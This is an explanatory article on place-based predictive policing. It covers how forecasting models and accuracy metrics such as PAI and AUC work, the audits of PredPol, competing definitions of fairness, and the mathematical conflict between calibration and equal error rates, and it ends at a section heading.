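# The trade-off between accuracy and fairness in place-based crime forecasting

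## What does a place-based crime forecast predict, and how is its accuracy scored?

Place-based crime forecasting uses past police records to estimate which small areas of a city will see the most crime over the coming hours, days or weeks. Police departments use the estimates to decide where officers patrol. The practice relies on an old observation in criminology that crime clusters. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a study of Seattle that found that half of all reported incidents over fourteen years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks.

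The areas at the top of such a ranking are often home to racial minorities. In 2021 the news site The Markup examined forecasts for 38 US jurisdictions from PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica. The forecasts directed officers disproportionately to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Researchers have since built forecasts that treat groups more evenly, and several have found that these fairer forecasts correctly predict fewer crimes. The measured loss depends a good deal on how accuracy is defined.

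Predictive policing includes forecasts about people and forecasts about places. The best-known forecast about people is Chicago's Strategic Subject List. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, the list gave residents a score from 0 to 500 between 2012 and 2019 for their likelihood of being involved in violence, as shooter or victim. A place-based forecast instead scores each cell, meaning a grid square or a census tract. Residents of a cell are not scored individually, but the patrols there affect all of them.

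### The patrol cycle

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the daily routine the researchers set up with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, in the UK. When a new crime report entered the department's database, software sent its date, time, type and address to a server, which assigned it to a cell in a grid of 150-metre squares. Early each morning, the server refitted the model to the last 365 days of records and ranked every cell by expected crime. In most divisions, a map showed the top 20 cells for each twelve-hour shift. Officers in Los Angeles received printed copies at roll call and spent what free time they had in the marked cells, where they decided for themselves what to do.

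Other forecasts follow the same procedure with different numbers. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018) divides Indianapolis into 300-metre cells and flags the top 50 each day. The number of flagged cells, usually written k, reflects how many places officers can visit. It need not be related to the number of crimes expected, which matters a great deal for some of the accuracy measures below.

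Forecasts can create a feedback loop. Patrols lead to stops and arrests, and records of these can enter the next morning's ranking, so a forecast may help produce the data that appear to confirm it. The extent of this depends on which records are used. The forecasts in the Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims rather than through patrols.

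The model predicts recorded crime. A burglary that nobody reports enters neither the model nor its accuracy score. This leaves out many crimes. According to a 2019 report by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, which The Markup cites, only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police.

### How models score a cell

Kernel density estimation, the standard method for drawing hot spot maps, smooths a map of past crimes into a continuous surface. Up to a constant, the density at a point is

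density = (1/h²) × Σ K(dᵢ/h)

where dᵢ is the distance from the point to past crime i, h is a search radius that the analyst picks, and K is a weight that shrinks with distance and reaches zero at the edge of the radius. A common choice for K is proportional to (1 − u²)², with u = dᵢ/h. A crime halfway to the edge then counts for 56% of a crime at the point itself. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, tested such maps on two years of records from Camden and Islington in London. With a full year of burglaries, their software set the radius at about 245 metres. The kernel maps consistently did better than maps that shade census areas or grid squares, or that draw ellipses round clusters.

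A basic kernel map gives last week's burglary the same weight as one from eleven months ago. Yet burglars often return to the same street within days, and the model behind PredPol makes use of this. It is a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, of the kind that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the version of Mohler, Short and colleagues, the expected rate of crime in a cell at time t is

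λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μ is constant over time but differs between cells. The sum covers past crimes in the cell, which occurred at times tᵢ, and each adds a boost to the rate that then fades. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and 1/ω is the average wait before such a crime. For illustration, if θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary immediately raises the cell's rate by 0.02 crimes a day. The boost halves after about a week and, in total, adds an average of one extra crime for every five burglaries.

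Nobody can observe which crimes triggered which, so the fitting procedure computes, for each recorded crime, the probability that an earlier crime triggered it and the probability that it belongs to the background. It then re-estimates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values converge.

In practice, the background rate seems to largely determine which cells the model flags, so patrols keep going to much the same streets even though the forecast may be updated daily. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 97% of the cells that the model flagged on one day were flagged again the next day, and 62% were still flagged a month later. The police analyst who drew competing maps by hand repeated only 27% of the choices from one day to the next.

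Neural networks estimate the probability of crime without a fixed formula for how it spreads. The inputs for one cell-day (one cell on one day) can include recent crime counts in the cell and its neighbours and, in some designs, mobility data such as the number of trips into the area. The network computes the probability from these inputs through layers of weighted sums, and fitting adjusts the weights until the estimates for past cell-days are close to what happened. Kang and Kang's 2017 network for Chicago used crime statistics, demographic data, weather data and Google Street View images.

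Data other than past crime may not improve a forecast much. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe discussed a Swedish comparison of inputs. Adding the features of places and their residents made the predictions more accurate, but past crime alone already did well.

### Measures of accuracy

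Fairness studies report accuracy losses in different units, some in PAI and some in F1, and the same forecast can score well on one and poorly on the other. Suppose a city has 10,000 cells of equal size, and the forecast flags the 100 that police can patrol, or 1% of the area. On a given day, 50 cells have one crime each, and the forecast flagged six of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
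|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, or recall | crimes in flagged cells ÷ all crimes | 6 ÷ 50 = 12% |
| Precision | flagged cells with a crime ÷ all flagged cells | 6 ÷ 100 = 6% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.08 |
| Predictive accuracy index (PAI) | hit rate ÷ share of area flagged | 12% ÷ 1% = 12 |

The forecast is twelve times better than chance, yet its F1 is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a perfect forecast would score 0.67 here, because police flag 100 cells and only 50 have a crime.

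Chainey and colleagues introduced the Prediction Accuracy Index (PAI) because a forecast can reach a 100% hit rate by flagging the whole city. The PAI is (n/N) ÷ (a/A), where n/N is the hit rate, the share of all crimes that fall in the flagged area, and a/A is the share of the total area that is flagged. Flagging the whole city gives a PAI of 1, and flagging places at random also gives 1 on average. A forecast that captures 80% of crimes in 40% of the area has a PAI of 2.

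The PAI was meant to allow comparisons between study areas of different sizes, but it is less reliable for this than it looks. If the imaginary city gained an equal area of farmland where no crime occurs, the flagged cells would make up 0.5% of the total area and still catch 12% of the crimes. The PAI would double to 24 although the forecast had not changed. A similar effect may explain the results of Mohler, Short and colleagues, who scored their model on days when officers did not receive its forecasts. In Maidstone, a police district of 393 square kilometres, the flagged cells caught 9.8% of crimes and the PAI was 85.2. In Southwest Los Angeles, which covers 34 square kilometres, they caught 4.7% and the PAI was 3.5. Maidstone's hit rate was about twice as high, but its PAI was about 24 times as high. A PAI is therefore safest for comparing two models on the same city with the same number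 of flagged cells. In comparisons of this kind, the Hawkes model caught between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the human analysts, though several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, as the R Street Institute points out.

Precision and F1 have a different weakness in that they change with the base rate, the share of cell-days with a crime. If the imaginary city had 100 crimes in 100 different cells, and the flags again caught 12% of them, precision would double to 12% and F1 would rise to 0.12, but the PAI would stay at 12.

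The prediction efficiency index (PEI) divides the PAI by the highest PAI that the same amount of flagged area could have achieved. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, used both indices in a 2017 contest to forecast calls to the police in Portland, Oregon. Different teams won depending on which index the judges applied.

Unlike all of these measures, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a cutoff between flagged and unflagged cells. The curve plots the share of cell-days with a crime that are correctly flagged against the share of crime-free cell-days that are wrongly flagged, as the cutoff moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a random cell-day with a crime has a higher score than a random cell-day without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect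 ranking gives 1.

Because the AUC compares one cell-day with a crime against one without, it doesn't reflect how rare crime is, which police have to consider. If 50 of 1,000 cell-days have a crime, a model that catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 20% of the rest could easily have an AUC of almost 0.9, but it would raise 40 correct flags and 190 false ones.

### The Chicago model and the Plainfield check

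In 2022 Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a model that forecasts crime in Chicago a week ahead. It divides the city into cells roughly 1,000 feet across, searches for pairs of cells in which crime in one helps to predict crime in the other some days later, and combines these links into forecasts. The team reports a mean AUC of about 0.9 in its summary and 0.87 for both property and violent crime in its detailed results.

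For this figure, the team counted a prediction as correct if police recorded at least one crime in the cell on the predicted day, the day before or the day after. They left out cells where crime occurred on fewer than 5% of days. They also computed an AUC for each cell separately and averaged the results. This measures how well the model distinguishes days with crime from days without it in one place, but a commander with 20 patrols to assign mostly needs to know how places compare.

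For Chicago, the team reports a precision of 0.43 for property crime and 0.46 for violent crime, so more than half of the model's flags were false alarms. The model's plain accuracy, the share of all cell-days it classified correctly, was 0.93 for property crime and 0.94 for violent crime. But crime occurred on about 7% of the cell-days in the Chicago data, so a model that never flagged anything would have been right about 93% of the time.

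The team also tested the model across places. On the Portland contest data, it beat the best entry in 119 of 120 comparisons of PAI and PEI. This is stronger evidence of how the model would perform in police use, but the contestants had to submit their forecasts before the test months began, whereas the Chicago team worked with the data afterwards. No police department had deployed the model when *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) appeared.

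The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 Geolitica forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a crime, a success rate below 0.5%. Geolitica made the forecasts between February and December 2018 for the city of about 54,000 people.

Each forecast named one cell, one patrol shift of a little over eleven hours, and one type of crime or a pair of related types. The Markup counted a forecast as correct if police later recorded a crime of that type in that cell during that shift. The reporters were generous about location, using 600-foot squares where the company claimed 500-foot ones. They excluded the 129 forecasts where a patrol had visited, because an officer's presence might have prevented the crime, but including them made no real difference. Plainfield is unusually well suited to this test because officials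 there say they never used the software to direct patrols. Of the forecasts for robbery and aggravated assault, 0.6% were correct, compared with 0.1% of those for burglary.

The figure is thus a precision, and it could not have been high because Geolitica issued far more forecasts than there were recorded crimes to match. It issued 80 forecasts a day, while police recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period, little more than one a day. Even if each crime had fallen within exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only about 1.4%.

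The model in the field trial by Mohler, Short and colleagues also scores poorly by this measure. In Southwest Los Angeles, it flagged 40 cells a day on the 117 days when officers did not see its output, or 4,680 in all. Those cells contained 46 crimes, about one per hundred flags, even though the model caught more than twice as much crime as the analyst.

The forecasts in Plainfield caught 34 of the 336 crimes, a hit rate of 10%, which is slightly higher than the 9.8% in Maidstone, where the PAI was 85. The same hit rate is much less impressive in Plainfield, because Plainfield is a small place with a great many flags, while the flags in Maidstone covered about a thousandth of the land. The Markup gives no PAI. Its reporters judged the software only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and thought the 10% less useful for evaluating a product meant to tell officers where to go. That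 is reasonable from the standpoint of an officer who would have found nothing at more than 99 of every 100 stops. But the 0.5% figure is too harsh as a measure of how well the model ranked places, since most of the false alarms were unavoidable once someone had decided on 80 forecasts a day.

### Use and regulation

Few police departments now buy crime forecasting as a separate product. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020. That year Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing, according to the R Street Institute. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. The Markup reports that SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but says it bought none of its forecasting code. SoundThinking already owned another forecasting product, HunchLab,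 and now sells prediction as part of a larger package.

Speakers at the National Academies workshop noted that people in the field seldom say "predictive policing" any more, but the law professor Andrew Ferguson observed that predictive analytics have become common in everyday police systems. There is still little evidence that they reduce crime. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the workshop about a review of 161 studies. Only six were randomised field tests, and their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. The other 155 scored forecasts against past data.

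Regulation has focused on forecasts about people. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. The ban does not cover a model that ranks grid squares by the number of burglaries expected in each, because such a model does not profile anyone. In the United States, some members of Congress asked the Department of Justice in 2024 to stop funding both person-based and place-based predictive tools until recipients could show that they would not use them to discriminate.

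## What can fairness between groups mean when the forecast is about places?

Most definitions of fairness concern decisions about people, such as whether a bank approves as many loans for Black applicants as for White ones. Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues, in *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness*, list eight definitions from machine learning, all of which compare how individuals or groups fare. A crime forecast scores cells on a map, which have no race. To apply any of these definitions, researchers have to decide whom flagging a cell affects. They also have to decide what those people should receive equally, which depends on whether a patrol helps or harms them.

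### Attaching groups to cells

The simplest method labels each area by its largest group. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for neighbourhoods in Baltimore. In its example, a neighbourhood with 21 Black, 20 White and 10 Latino residents counts as Black, just as one where everybody is Black would. The comparison leaves out the 30 residents who are not Black, although they are the majority. This method loses less information in a segregated city like Baltimore. But only three of the city's neighbourhoods had a largest group that was neither Black nor White, and the study excluded them, so it provides little evidence about Latino residents.

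The alternative is to count residents. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) weights each correct or incorrect prediction by the number of people from each group who live in the census tract. If the model wrongly flags a tract with 3,000 Black and 1,000 White residents, the mistake adds 3,000 to the error total for Black residents and 1,000 to the error total for White residents.

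Weighting by residents counts mixed areas for everyone who lives in them, but it assumes that a patrol affects all residents of a tract equally, which may well be false. Police in Salisbury, Maryland, stopped Black people at twice the rate of White people, according to the methodology of The Markup's audit of PredPol (2021). If officers do the same within a single tract, weighting by residents understates the burden on Black residents.

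Both methods also depend on the size of the areas for which the census reports data. PredPol's cells were 500 feet across, but the auditors had recent figures on race only for block groups, which generally have 600 to 3,000 residents. In one mostly White block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every forecast fell on a block where almost all residents were Latino. An analysis by block group would count those forecasts as mostly affecting White people.

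To see how common this was, The Markup examined 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census, which had figures for individual blocks. In 89 of them, the forecasts fell mainly on blocks with a higher share of Black and Latino residents than the block group as a whole. These were only 2% of the block groups in the audit, but they suggest that the audit's main figures may understate the disparity.

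Some cells have no residents. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts marked shopping-centre car parks, sports fields and other businesses in affluent White neighbourhoods. The audit attributed those forecasts to the people living nearby, who might never meet any officers sent there.

People who spend the day away from home create a similar problem. A cleaner who lives in a quiet suburb and works in a heavily patrolled city centre counts as unpatrolled under either method. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) argues that fairness tests can miss unequal treatment if they tie each person to one location instead of an activity space, the set of areas where the person regularly spends time. In the paper's example, people who regularly visit the same place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block are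 approved for a loan 40% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone else, a gap that no single address would reveal.

Their method uses records of people's movements to link each person to the areas where they stay often and long enough to matter. It then searches for combinations of areas whose visitors receive outcomes significantly different from everyone else's. It detected the unfairness that the researchers had planted in thousands of artificial datasets. They did not apply it to policing, and doing so would require tracking where individuals go, which raises its own privacy problems. Wu and Frias-Martinez feed their model coarser movement data, taken from mobile phones, on daily trips between census tracts, but they still measure fairness by where people live.

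### The criteria in one example

Suppose a city has two areas, A and B, with 1,000 cell-days each and the same number of residents per cell. Crime occurs on 50 cell-days in A and 200 in B. A model flags 60 cell-days in A and 240 in B, and half the flags in each area are correct.

| Outcome | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag and crime (true positive, TP) | 30 | 120 |
| Flag but no crime (false positive, FP) | 30 | 120 |
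| Crime but no flag (false negative, FN) | 20 | 80 |
| No flag and no crime (true negative, TN) | 920 | 680 |

Each criterion of fairness requires some rate to be the same in both areas.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Formula | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of cell-days with a flag | (TP + FP) ÷ all cell-days | 6% | 24% |
| Predictive parity | Share of flags that are correct | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 50% | 50% |
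| Equal false negative rates | Share of cell-days with crime that have no flag | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 40% | 40% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of crime-free cell-days that have a flag | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 3.2% | 15% |
| Equal flags per crime | Flags compared with crimes | (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FN) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Equal police-to-crime ratio | Area's share of patrols compared with its share of crimes | (patrols ÷ all patrols) ÷ (crimes ÷ all crimes) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

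The last row assumes that each flag leads to one patrol. The model treats the two areas the same by four of these measures and very differently by the other two.

Demographic parity is the only criterion in the table that does not depend on crime. Mohler, Raje and colleagues define it by shares, so that a group with 30% of the population should receive 30% of the patrol. Wu and Frias-Martinez call it statistical parity. Their formula has false negatives where false positives belong, but their description in words matches the table. Equal flagging does not guarantee equal patrol time, because officers decide how long to stay. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most forecast locations and more than an hour at some.

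The model fails error-rate parity, which requires both false positive and false negative rates to be equal. A flag is equally reliable in both places, but B's false positive rate is almost five times A's because B has four times as many wrong flags and fewer crime-free cell-days to divide them by. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that any accurate model should be expected to produce gaps like this when risk differs between groups, and a calibrated forecast cannot in general avoid them.

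They prefer a rule that treats equally risky people alike, whatever their group. For places, that would mean flagging the riskiest cells and accepting unequal rates, as a neutral model already does. But they allow exceptions where decisions have large indirect effects. Patrols could qualify if they influence the records used to make the next forecast.

The number of flags per crime is the hit rate divided by the precision, here 60% ÷ 50% = 1.2. If two areas have equal false negative rates and predictive parity, they also have the same number of flags per crime. The reverse does not hold, because A would still have 1.2 flags per crime if all 60 of its flags were wrong. Wu and Frias-Martinez take the flags-per-crime measure from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's 2016 study of forecasts of drug crime in Oakland, California.

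Semsar and colleagues compute the police-to-crime ratio for each neighbourhood, then average it separately over all Black and all White neighbourhoods. They add a small constant to each count to avoid dividing by zero when a neighbourhood has no crime. A neighbourhood with one officer and no crime then gets a very high ratio that depends mainly on the size of the constant, so quiet neighbourhoods can dominate the average. The researchers report the absolute difference between the two averages, so readers cannot tell from it which group received more police relative to its crime.

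Calibration requires the model's scores as well as its flags, so it isn't in the table. For every score s and every group, it demands that

P(crime | score = s, group) = s

If a calibrated model gives some cells in A and some in B a 10% risk, crime should occur in 10% of those cells in each area. Corbett-Davies and Goel require only that the rate be the same in every group, even if it differs from the score. Predictive parity is weaker because it concerns only the flagged cells. In the example, crime occurred on 2.1% of unflagged cell-days in A (20 of 940) and 10.5% in B (80 of 760), so a model that gave all of them the same score would not be calibrated.

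Calibration alone doesn't guarantee much. A model could give every cell-day in A a risk of 5% and every cell-day in B a risk of 20%, which are the true averages. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but every patrol would go to B, including to B's safest streets. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such scores to redlining, in which banks turned down creditworthy applicants because of their neighbourhood.

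The size of the gap also depends on how researchers assign groups to cells. Suppose A is 80% White and 20% Black, and B is the reverse. Labeling each by its majority group makes A White and B Black, with flag rates of 6% and 24%, a ratio of four to one. Weighting the same flags by residents gives 9.6% for White people and 20.4% for Black people, a ratio of about two to one, because some White people live in B and some Black people live in A.

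### Patrol as a burden and as a protection

Whether the model is fair to B depends on what a patrol does to the people who live there. Officers may stop, search or arrest residents, most of whom have committed no crime. Someone concerned mainly with this burden will object to the false positive rates, because officers are sent to 15% of B's crime-free cell-days but 3.2% of A's. A stricter critic will insist on demographic parity, because being stopped is just as unpleasant for an innocent person when there has been a burglary nearby.

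If patrols mainly protect people, B should have more of them. B has four times as much crime and four times as many flags, and the model misses the same share of crimes in both areas. On this view, equal flag rates would be unfair to B, because splitting the 300 flags evenly would give A three flags for every crime and B 0.75. A related proposal would give offences in every district the same chance of detection.

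Residents of B see four times as many fruitless patrols as residents of A, and four times as many crimes with no patrol nearby. They may have reason to complain about both. Semsar and colleagues describe a similar combination of complaints in Baltimore, where people protested after Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died from injuries he suffered in police custody. The protesters objected to heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests, but also to slow and insufficient responses when Black residents called for help.

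Evidence suggests that police both protect and burden the same communities. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides, with a per capita effect twice as large for Black victims as for White victims. Larger forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes, with a larger drop for crimes with Black suspects. But they made more arrests for minor offences, disproportionately of Black people.

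The study covers 242 large US cities from 1981 to 2018, according to Barnard College's *Prof. Morgan Williams Jr. Publishes New Research*. It took 10 to 17 new officers to prevent one homicide a year, and each officer added 7 to 22 low-level arrests. If the arrests are also annual, that is between 70 and about 370 arrests for each homicide prevented. In the cities with the largest Black populations, hiring more police disproportionately increased low-level arrests without bringing equal gains in safety, according to the University of Oregon's *Study finds largely Black cities are over- or under-policed*.

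These estimates concern the size of a police force, while a forecast changes where existing officers go. Evidence on patrols in particular places is also mixed. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 review by the National Academy of Sciences, which found that concentrating police on hot spots reduces crime in the short term without simply moving it to nearby streets. The Markup cites a 2019 study of New York City, which found that extra policing of hot spots lowered the school performance of Black boys from those neighbourhoods.

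How a flag affects people in the area probably depends largely on what officers do when they arrive, which a count of flags does not measure. Officials in some cities that used PredPol said that officers often drove to the marked cell and did their paperwork there. That may deter a burglar and is unlikely to bother anyone else. But in Los Angeles, an officer stopped a man for smoking near a train station at a time and place that PredPol had flagged. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fine, and the man spent the night in jail. Police departments generally would not say whether a forecast had led to such an arrest.

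Critics of place-based forecasts have mostly seen patrols as a burden. Einarsson and colleagues, two of whom work for SoundThinking, say they know of no critical paper arguing that such systems have different error rates for different racial groups. This is partly why they use demographic parity as their measure. Wu and Frias-Martinez compare error rates in a paper from the same year, so the debate is no longer only about how many patrols each group receives.

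### The 2021 audit of PredPol

The best-known evidence of unequal patrols comes from The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation with the news site Gizmodo. The reporters found PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, which the company had sent to 38 police and sheriff's departments over nearly three years. They matched each forecast to a census block group. For each jurisdiction, they compared residents of the 5% of block groups that received the most forecasts with the population as a whole.

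In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. This appears to count jurisdictions where either group was over-represented, which makes a high number more likely. The Black share alone was higher in 25 jurisdictions, and the Latino share in 21, just over half. The result for White residents is clearer. Only eight jurisdictions had a higher White share in the most-targeted block groups, while 28 had a higher White share in the least-targeted ones.

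Across all block groups, the link between race and forecasts was weak. The number of forecasts had a median correlation of 0.16 with the presence of Black residents, 0.14 with that of Latino residents and −0.26 with that of White residents, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend.

But some local differences were extreme. In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol issued 2,900 forecasts over 29 months for a low-income housing complex in a neighbourhood with six times the city's average share of Black residents. It issued 154 for a mostly White area about four miles away.

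All of this concerns demographic parity. The audit found the equivalent of the example's 6% and 24%, but it had no crime counts, so it could not calculate flags per crime or error rates. Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, defended the company with an explanation that depends on those missing counts, saying that if some areas received more patrols, it was because people there reported more crime.

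MacDonald also saw patrols as protection. PredPol's founders had published a version of the model that distributed patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company had not adopted this version because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

The journalist Jesse Singal made a similar objection in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*. Singal argued that an accurate forecast would also flag poorer and Blacker neighbourhoods more often if those neighbourhoods had more crime, and that the reporters had not checked whether this forecast was accurate. The Markup's reporters wrote in their methodology that they were unable to check, and their 2023 test of accuracy covered only Plainfield.

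The reporters answered the point about crime rates by saying that police records exaggerate the difference in crime between Black and White victims' neighbourhoods, because White victims of violence are less likely to go to the police. Singal replied that this effect is small next to the difference in crime itself, and the figures support him. Between 2006 and 2010, Black victims reported 54% of violent crimes and White victims 46%. In 2008, according to a survey of victims, Black people were about 2.2 times as likely as White people to suffer a completed violent crime. Unequal reporting would raise that ratio to about 2.6 in police records, so most of the recorded gap would remain if both groups reported equally.

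This makes it plausible, but does not show, that much of the disparity reflected real differences in crime. Singal's figures are national, they cover violence but not the burglaries and car crimes that PredPol also forecast, and they describe victims rather than places. The defence is also much weaker for drug offences, because police mostly discover these themselves and surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Four of the 38 jurisdictions used PredPol to forecast drug offences, against the company's advice.

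Singal also objected that the article treated patrols as harmful in themselves. The article quoted several local activists, including an anti-hunger campaigner in Birmingham, Alabama, who said that a heavier police presence "reopens generational trauma". Polls suggest that this is a minority view. In a Gallup survey about a month after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, 81% of Black Americans and 83% of Hispanic Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, 46% of Black residents said in 2021 that their neighbourhood had too few police, compared with 26% of White residents.

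The poll results count against treating every additional patrol as a harm. But the poll questions were about police presence in general, and people who want more officers nearby may not want those officers to make stops. The results also don't settle what police owe the 19% of Black respondents who wanted to see less of them, since a patrol cannot serve one household on a street and leave out the next.

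## Why can a forecast not have both calibration and equal error rates?

In the example with areas A and B, half of the flags were correct in each area and the model missed 40% of the crimes in each, yet B's false positive rate was almost five times A's. Because the areas have different base rates, no change short of perfect prediction could equalize the false positive rates without making the areas differ in either the share of flags that were correct or the share of crimes missed. In general, when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect forecast cannot have both predictive parity and error-rate parity. Calibration conflicts with equal error rates in a similar but slightly looser way.

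Researchers published both results in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers. The proofs don't depend on what the model scores, so they also apply to cells on a map.

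### How the base rate ties the error rates together

Take an area with n cell-days and a base rate of p. Crime occurs on p × n of them, and the model flags all but the share it misses, which is the false negative rate (FNR). The number of correct flags is therefore

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × n

Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are correct. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is one if the PPV is 50% and three if it is 25%. So the number of wrong flags is

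FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) divides these by the (1 − p) × n crime-free cell-days. Putting the pieces together gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived the conflict from this identity, in which p/(1 − p) is the odds of crime. The odds are 1 to 19 in A and 1 to 4 in B, which is 4.75 times as high. If the PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both areas, B's false positive rate must therefore also be 4.75 times A's. The false positive rates can be equal only if the PPV or the false negative rate differs between the areas.

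| Case | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, originally | 3.2% | 40% | 50% |
| B, originally | 15% | 40% | 50% |
| A raised to B's rate, missing as many crimes as before | 15% | 40% | 17% |
| B lowered to A's rate, with flags as reliable as before | 3.2% | 87% | 50% |
| B lowered to A's rate, missing as many crimes as before | 3.2% | 40% | 83% |

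In the third row, police send about 112 extra patrols to cell-days in A on which nothing happens. In the fourth row, they stop patrolling most of B and miss 175 of its 200 crimes. Residents of B would welcome the last row, but it requires a much better model, whose flags would be more reliable in B than in A.

The base rates in Chouldechova's COMPAS data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so the odds differed by a factor of 1.6. COMPAS had predictive parity at most cutoffs, and at each of those the difference in base rates made unequal error rates unavoidable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The scores are calibrated by construction, and the groups' error rates differ at every cutoff.

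### Calibration and average scores

Predictive parity is defined on flags, which depend on where police set the cutoff. The theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) applies to the scores themselves, so it uses average scores instead of error rates. The average score of cell-days with a crime should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of cell-days without one.

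Consider 100 cell-days with a score of 10%. Their scores add up to 10, and if the model is calibrated, crime occurs on 10 of them. The same is true at every other score, so all the scores in a group add up to its number of cell-days with a crime, and the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of cell-days with a crime and y the average score of those without. Then

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

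which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If a calibrated forecast gives cell-days with a crime an average score of 30% in both areas, crime-free cell-days have an average score of 3.7% in A and 17.5% in B, because the odds of crime are higher in B. Two areas with different odds can have the same average scores for both kinds of cell-day only if the forecast gives a risk of 100% to every cell-day with a crime and 0% to every other.

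This leaves two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show why there are no others by plotting the two errors, y and 1 − x, against each other. The calibrated forecasts for a group lie on a straight line whose slope depends only on the group's base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates meet only where both errors are zero, which is perfect prediction.

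Neither exception helps police much. Even the Chicago model's flags were wrong more than half the time, and changing the data does not change the city's base rates. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), one study resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

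Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. An area's flag rate is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If A and B have the same error rates, their flag rates differ by the gap in base rates times (1 − FNR − FPR). With a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 15% in both areas, the model would flag 17.25% of cell-days in A and 24% in B. The difference disappears only if the model flags crime-free cell-days as often as those with a crime, which makes it no better than chance.

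Calibration also rules out equal average scores overall when base rates differ, because each group's average must equal its base rate. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove all three conflicts from one equation. They also show that a forecast can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another, even with equal base rates, if the groups' data differ in some way.

Wu and Frias-Martinez test crime forecasts for demographic parity and for equality of both error rates. Where base rates differ, no useful forecast can pass all three tests exactly, so improving the result on one may worsen the result on another. Readers may not see this if a study reports only one measure.

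### Flags with equal error rates from calibrated scores

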